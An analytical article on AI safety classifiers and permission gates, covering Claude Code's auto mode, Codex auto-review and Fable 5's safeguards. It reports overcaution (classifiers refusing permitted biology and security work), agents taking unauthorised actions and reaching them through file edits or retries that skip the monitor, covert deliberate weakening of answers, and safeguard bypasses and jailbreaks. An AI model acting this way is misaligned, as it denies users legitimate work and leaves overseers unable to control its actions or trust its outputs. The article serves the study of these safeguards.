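### Approval fatigue and the study of 1,053 testers

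Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on what would happen without the classifier. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve dozens of routine commands a day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine some decisions closely.

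Many users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI says it favoured precision over recall in its automatic code reviewer because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment on code that wasn't their own. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

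| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped only 89.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

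The gap is far too large to be chance, and the paired design means that neither side had easier commands. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gave no false positive rate for either side, even though a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own systems. And because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study didn't test the cases of unclear consent that cause most of auto mode's misses.

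Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It comes from sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

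The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions planted in outside content could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the gate. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. The developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result.

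### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

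For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, covered only jobs with that ticket number, that owner and the stated environment. The researchers placed similar but unauthorised items alongside the authorised ones. They ran the requests in isolated containers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and judged each of its 253 attempts to change something.

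| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never received. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary data files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited those data files directly, and auto mode allowed the edits without a check. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

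Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to avoid the classifier. Version control may be a good enough safeguard when an edit changes source code, but it is less useful when the edit immediately changes a running system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier in a later version, 2.1.288. An exact monitor has to observe every action, but auto mode leaves some unchecked to avoid slowing down routine work.

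Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70%, probably mainly because the benchmark tested very fine distinctions. For example, whether the agent may cancel a job can depend on who owns it, but that information would usually appear in the results of earlier actions, which auto mode removes. A careful person who saw only the user's request and the proposed command would also have struggled with some of these cases.

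The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block gave almost no indication of whether the action was authorised. The 32% figure is somewhat inflated because the agent retried some blocked restarts one at a time, and each retry counted again. Results also varied by task. For job cancellation, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 10.5% of authorised ones when unchecked edits are included in the totals.

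The classifier blocked more actions, both correctly and incorrectly, when the stakes were higher. For requests that concerned live systems or shared resources, the overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

The study used only one model and one run per request. A language model judged the actions, though a human reviewer agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command would discard. Ji and colleagues warn that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately tested the boundary of the user's permission. For ordinary work, their 81% is probably much too high, while Anthropic's 17% may be too low if many overeager actions go unnoticed.

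The classifier missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the study of testers, about 17% of the overeager actions that employees had noticed, and 70% of the checked actions in the stress test, where permission was hardest to determine. The comparison is rough because the versions and test methods differed, but it suggests that a classifier of this kind is much better at recognising dangerous commands than at working out the limits of a vague request.

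### Why a denial can cost so little

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. Claude receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A mistaken denial usually leads to one retry.

Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long session. At 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail needlessly.

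The best threshold for blocking is lower when a false positive does less harm. Suppose a missed violation does 100 units of harm. If a wrongful block ends the session and does 20 units of harm, blocking minimizes expected harm when the probability of a violation exceeds about 17%. If the agent only has to retry, and a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to about 1%. Returning denials to the agent is therefore a reason to block on weaker evidence than if each refusal were final.

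When an agent retries after a block, it may settle for a worse solution or have no alternative to the action it proposed. It may also propose a different action that does the same harm but that the classifier allows. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time.

Auto mode therefore stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The limit of 20 would be too low with the first stage alone, because at a false positive rate of 8.5% an agent would reach it after about 235 harmless actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

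*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic published this account to promote the product, and the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. A Gusto engineer also told Vorwerck that he still checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes.

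### Denials that the user cannot override

Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode, which are categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. One is sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add further categories.

Hard denies address the typical miss because the classifier no longer has to decide whether a vague remark amounted to permission. They will also block some actions the user wants, such as when a developer does intend to publish a piece of code. The classifier must still recognise which actions fall under a hard deny. An upload may be routine if it goes to a team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one, so auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before allowing it.

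A rule on a specific command needs less judgement. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their settings to forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. Such a rule is closer to the named action in the theorem, but if it matches the text of a command, it covers only the forms its author listed.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Most actions stay inside those limits and run without review. When an action would go beyond them, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

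The sandbox can enforce its limits without judging intentions, so the reviewing agent has fewer decisions to make. OpenAI advises users to set up the sandbox so that it covers routine work. This doesn't remove the gap that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode, since a harmful edit that the sandbox permits would also go ahead without review.

OpenAI reports that, in its own use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. This is some of the best available evidence that denials often cause little disruption, though a substantial share didn't lead to a solution. Like auto mode, auto-review stops the agent after repeated denials.

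The two companies' error rates are hard to compare. According to the website Claw Times, OpenAI estimates that auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often than the default approval mode, but that figure doesn't measure how often auto-review is right. OpenAI also measured safety on partly synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions, whereas Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real cases.

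OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a Codex user can select one recently denied action and approve it for a single retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewing agent examines the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

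## What to do with doubtful outputs

A gate can do more with a doubtful output than pass or refuse it. It can request a partial answer from the model, send the request to a weaker model, or ask the user a question. The provider can also pass the output and have someone review it later, or apply looser rules to professionals whose identity it has checked. These responses usually inconvenience a legitimate user less than a refusal does, which changes how much evidence the gate needs before it acts.

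### Partial answers and questions to the user

OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, which it calls "safe completions". Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the weakness of training a model to sort requests into harmful and harmless. Someone who asks how much current will ignite a firework may be planning a display or building a bomb, but a model trained that way can only answer in full or refuse.

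The newer training evaluates the answer instead of the request. It multiplies each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general safety advice without the circuit details scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the training favours the advice. OpenAI reports that its models became safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful, and that their remaining mistakes were less severe.

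A gate can't write a partial answer itself, but it could return a flagged answer to the model and request a version without the doubtful part, as auto mode returns a denied action to the agent. It would then have to check the new version too.

Asking the user a question works well when the user has information the gate lacks and no reason to lie. If an agent proposes to overwrite a shared branch, one question can settle whether the user wants that. Questions are much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can lie, for example by claiming to be a nurse. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of being harmful. If 95% of legitimate users and 90% of attackers would give a convincing reason when asked, hearing one lowers that chance only to about 9.5%.

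### How fallback changes the threshold

Fallback means handing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Under the rule derived earlier, if a miss does 9 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1, the gate should block when the probability of a violation is above 10%. If getting the weaker model's answer does a legitimate user only 0.1 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. Among outputs right at that threshold, the gate diverts about 90 legitimate requests for each violation it stops, and the combined harm to those 90 users equals the harm of one miss.

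This calculation assumes that fallback prevents all the harm, but the weaker model may still give an attacker some help. Let m be the harm that remains when a forbidden request goes to the weaker model, and suppose that an outright refusal leaves none. Falling back is better than passing when

p > 0.1 / (0.1 + 9 − m),

and refusing is better than falling back when

p > 0.9 / (0.9 + m).

The 0.9 is the extra loss to a legitimate user when the gate refuses instead of falling back.

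| Harm left after fallback (m) | Pass below | Fall back between | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% and 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% and 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.6% and 23% | 23% |

If the weaker model gives attackers almost no help, the gate should switch to it on slight suspicion but refuse only when a violation is at least 90% likely. Having this softer option therefore lowers the evidence needed to intervene and raises the evidence needed to refuse. If switching to the weaker model still allowed more than 8.1 of the 9 units of harm, doing so would never be the best choice.

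The figure of 0.1 is also an average. It may suit someone who sees a fallback once a month, but a virologist whose questions all go to the weaker model can't use the stronger one at all.

### Later review and verified access

A provider can let a doubtful output through and keep a record for later review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. For its most capable models, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days. It says it uses the records to detect new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and to find false positives.

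Later review can't undo harm. A reviewer who reads a dangerous recipe the next day can close the account, but the user still has the recipe. Review is more useful for limiting repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden output past the classifier has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider notices and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%, although the attacker may open another account.

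Verified access changes the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose one in 1,000 public requests on some topic is harmful, and the gate assigns a certain answer a 10% chance of being forbidden. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified professionals is harmful, and the requests otherwise look alike, the same answer to a professional has about a 0.1% chance of being forbidden. The gate can then pass answers for verified users that it should block for the public.

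Verification takes time and requires users to give up some privacy. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in November 2026. Individuals need a paid plan or API access, an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and can get only the basic "Defense" tier. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days, while organisations that want the "Red Team" tier may wait up to two weeks. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, except in special cases. They must also replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days, which addresses the risk of a thief using a trusted person's account.

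### The case for blocking doubtful outputs

Some violations could do so much harm that even a small chance of one outweighs many wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find anywhere else. If a miss were a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, weighing each error by its likelihood and harm would in practice mean blocking anything that was not plainly harmless.

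The most dangerous requests may be among the doubtful ones, because legitimate research can also involve pathogens and toxins. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers exploit this overlap by making dangerous work look like ordinary research. A classifier that blocks only clear violations might therefore stop careless people but miss those most able to carry out an attack.

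As explained earlier, a low average error rate is little protection against someone who searches for the misses. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss. Let:

- α be the share of uses that come from an adversary;
- σ be the probability that an adversary obtains a forbidden output that the gate passes;
- λ be the smallest loss that such an output causes.

A use then leads to a loss of at least λ with probability ασ. No loss is negative, so other uses can't offset this one, and the expected loss per use is at least

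α × σ × λ.

In an invented example, one use in ten million comes from an adversary, who succeeds 1% of the time, and each success does as much harm as ten million wrongful refusals. If one wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, the bound is 0.01 units per use. If the gate wrongly refuses 0.05% of uses, those refusals do only 0.0005 units of harm per use, a twentieth as much. Halving the adversary's chance of success would prevent at least 0.005 units of harm per use, which would justify raising wrongful refusals to as much as 0.55% of uses.

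Amer and colleagues assume values for the three quantities rather than deriving them, and a provider can only guess how many of its users are adversaries. The bound also overstates the benefit of blocking if λ includes harm that would happen anyway, such as when an attacker can get the same help from an unguarded model.

Attackers can also ask for several permitted outputs and combine them into a forbidden whole, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic attack.

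To guard against determined attackers, Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and explains that many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past what the classifier normally allows. If the margin is wide, such a jailbreak unlocks additional harmless answers while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

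Broad blocking can also allow a model to be released sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. During that time, biologists whose questions went to the older model were no worse off than if Fable 5 had not launched, and people in other fields could use the new model. This argument is convincing for a temporary measure, but it becomes weaker the longer the broad blocking lasts.

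### Claude Fable 5 at its launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and offered selected organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On Fable 5, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. It said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back.

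An average over all sessions therefore gave biologists little idea of what to expect. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, shows how broad the biology classifier was. The test put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Subject | Questions | Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
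| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered every question, including one about natural selection in giraffes that Fable 5 blocked. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects and doesn't predict how often ordinary users would be blocked. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the classifier responded to more than signs of weapons work.

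In this test, which used Claude Code, a block produced an error message and no answer from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, switched models automatically, but that developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had enabled fallback. Developers without fallback got no answer when a block was wrong, so the low threshold that fallback can justify was too low for them.

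Security researchers complained too. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who wrote that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, thought the classifier reacted to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that routine work on incident response and forensics went to Opus 4.8, according to a report on longform.social. All three described early impressions, not measurements. In the unsigned test, Fable 5 answered all 15 questions on computer security, which counts against the keyword explanation. The classifier may have reacted more to practical tasks than to factual questions.

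### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on its safety, also disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic anti-science, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the practice "secret sabotage". The next day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. According to its announcement, which Willison quotes, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred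 Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Hiding a block keeps an attacker from easily telling which wordings fail, but it also makes a wrongful block much more harmful. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request or try another model, while a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Hiding blocks also hurts users whose requests the gate never flagged, because anyone who gets a poor answer may now suspect that the answer was deliberately weakened.

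### A bypass that led to more blocking

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

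Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only its safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

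If Anthropic's assessment is right, the margin worked as intended, since the bypass gave nobody a dangerous ability they couldn't get from other models. But the company had to withdraw its product for more than two weeks. A provider in that position has a reason to block doubtful requests even when it believes they are harmless.

### The August rewrite and the months after it

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, study biology and do some clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged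 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

The announcement gave no miss rate. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. Readers can't tell from a drop in fallbacks whether safety suffered. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks at launch included ten dangerous requests, and the new classifier flags only 150 of the same 1,000 requests. The reduction is 85% whether it catches all ten dangerous requests or misses them all.

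Anthropic's explanation is that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. This is plausible, since a classifier that blocks harmless questions, such as ones about giraffes, can become much less strict without missing anything dangerous. To confirm it, Anthropic would have to publish the recall of both classifiers on the same set of attacks.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, because a second 85% cut would have brought the total reduction in fallbacks to about 98%. The August figure combines all of Anthropic's products, and the September cybersecurity figure covers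 only some users, so neither predicts the change for a particular product or customer.

Anthropic uses similar checks on its Opus models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less common on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 uses a probe and a second model, as in the cascade described earlier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, so a file or web page can trigger a fallback even if the user's message is harmless. The company is also trying to reduce false positives by considering signs that an account is trustworthy.

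Another complaint came from a developer who asked Claude Code in November 2026 to look for simple security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. His post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), objects to the ID check, the wait and the data retention that verified access requires. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

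KIberblick points out that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on systems that the user owns, so the policy seems to have permitted the work that the gate blocked. The gate couldn't confirm that the product was his. This is one person's account, and he doesn't say which Claude model he used, so it shows that such blocks still happened but not how often.

### What over-blocking can cost

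The most serious documented case of a blocked defender comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, a system of AI agents, which OpenAI later said was driven by its own models, broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial language models, but the models blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

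Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, reported the refusals itself, which makes the report credible. The evidence that the refusals did lasting damage is weaker. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

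Many organisations can't switch to an open model at short notice. Talos, a security research group, notes that Hugging Face could because hosting open models is its business, while most security teams lack the equipment and skills. A hospital under the same attack might have had to read the log by hand. Talos also argues that attackers don't face this problem, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. The argument is strong for tasks that open models do well, but it doesn't apply to tasks that only the guarded model can do, because a refusal then leaves the attacker without a substitute.

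Blocked users may also leave. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. When legitimate users move to an unguarded model, the original provider loses business, but the public is only slightly less protected. If people with harmful aims move too, the provider can no longer review their requests or close their accounts.

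Amer and colleagues argue more generally that blocking permitted outputs can itself be dangerous. A research tool might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that would reveal a vulnerability. A gate might even suppress criticism that would expose a fault in its own policy. People who rely on the gate would find these omissions hard to notice, because they can know that a filter exists without knowing what it has removed.

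The paper connects this to its theorem about exact gates. Suppose a provider promises that its gate will block every forbidden output and pass every permitted output whose absence could cause harm. If the provider must keep this promise whichever permitted output turns out to be essential, the gate must pass every permitted output, which makes it exact. No such gate exists for an undecidable policy and a model that can emit any string.

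Few providers would need to promise that much. Several answers can meet the same need, so it may be enough for the gate to pass one useful warning about each danger, and Amer and colleagues don't claim that this is impossible. They also present the lost remedy and the missed vulnerability as possibilities, not as findings about any real filter. Their argument means that a provider can't assume a wrongful block is harmless just because blocking is the cautious choice, but it doesn't show that blocking less is safer.

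### A precedent in European copyright law

The EU has already faced this choice with automatic copyright filters. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to block works that rightholders have identified. In practice, this often requires an automatic filter. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the provisions that impose this duty, arguing that they violated freedom of expression.

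The Court rejected Poland's challenge in April 2022, in case C-401/19, but it interpreted the duty narrowly. It held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content and could therefore block lawful communications. The law also can't require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess the content independently to find it unlawful.

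The European Commission had set a similar standard in its 2021 guidance on the article. Platforms should in principle automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as an exact copy of an entire film. A doubtful upload, such as a video that includes a short extract to criticise it, should normally go online, and a person can review it if the rightholder objects.

The guidance allows more caution with content whose unauthorised release could cause rightholders significant economic harm, such as a film that has not yet reached cinemas. Rightholders can identify such content, and platforms should take extra care when it is uploaded. A person may quickly check those uploads before they appear.

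The precedent is only an analogy for AI models, because the ruling concerns what the law may require platforms to do to their users' speech, not what a company chooses to let its own model write. A platform can also take down an infringing film, and a court can award damages, but neither remedy helps much once someone has used instructions for a biological weapon.

### Where the two sides disagree

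People who would block doubtful outputs and people who would block only clear violations can accept the same rule for weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrongful block, yet choose different thresholds because they disagree about facts. One such fact is how much harm a miss would do beyond what an attacker could do anyway. Anthropic tested this for the Amazon bypass by giving the same tasks to weaker models, and anyone who proposes a strict classifier could run the same comparison. A miss adds little harm if freely available models give equally useful answers, but if only the guarded model can help and the potential harm is severe, blocking on weak evidence is justified.

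They also disagree about how much harm a wrongful block does. A student asking about giraffes may get as good an answer from Opus 4.8 as from Fable 5, but a security team responding to an attack may lose hours it can't make up if its request is refused. A provider could measure part of this difference by giving the same legitimate requests to both models and asking specialists in each field to compare the answers. It should also count the users who got no answer because fallback was switched off.

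The remaining disagreement is about whether anything else will stop the harm when the classifier misses a harmful output. A clerk can cancel a payment that an agent wrongly prepared, if the money hasn't left yet. But after a chatbot reveals how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the user still has that information even if later review identifies them.
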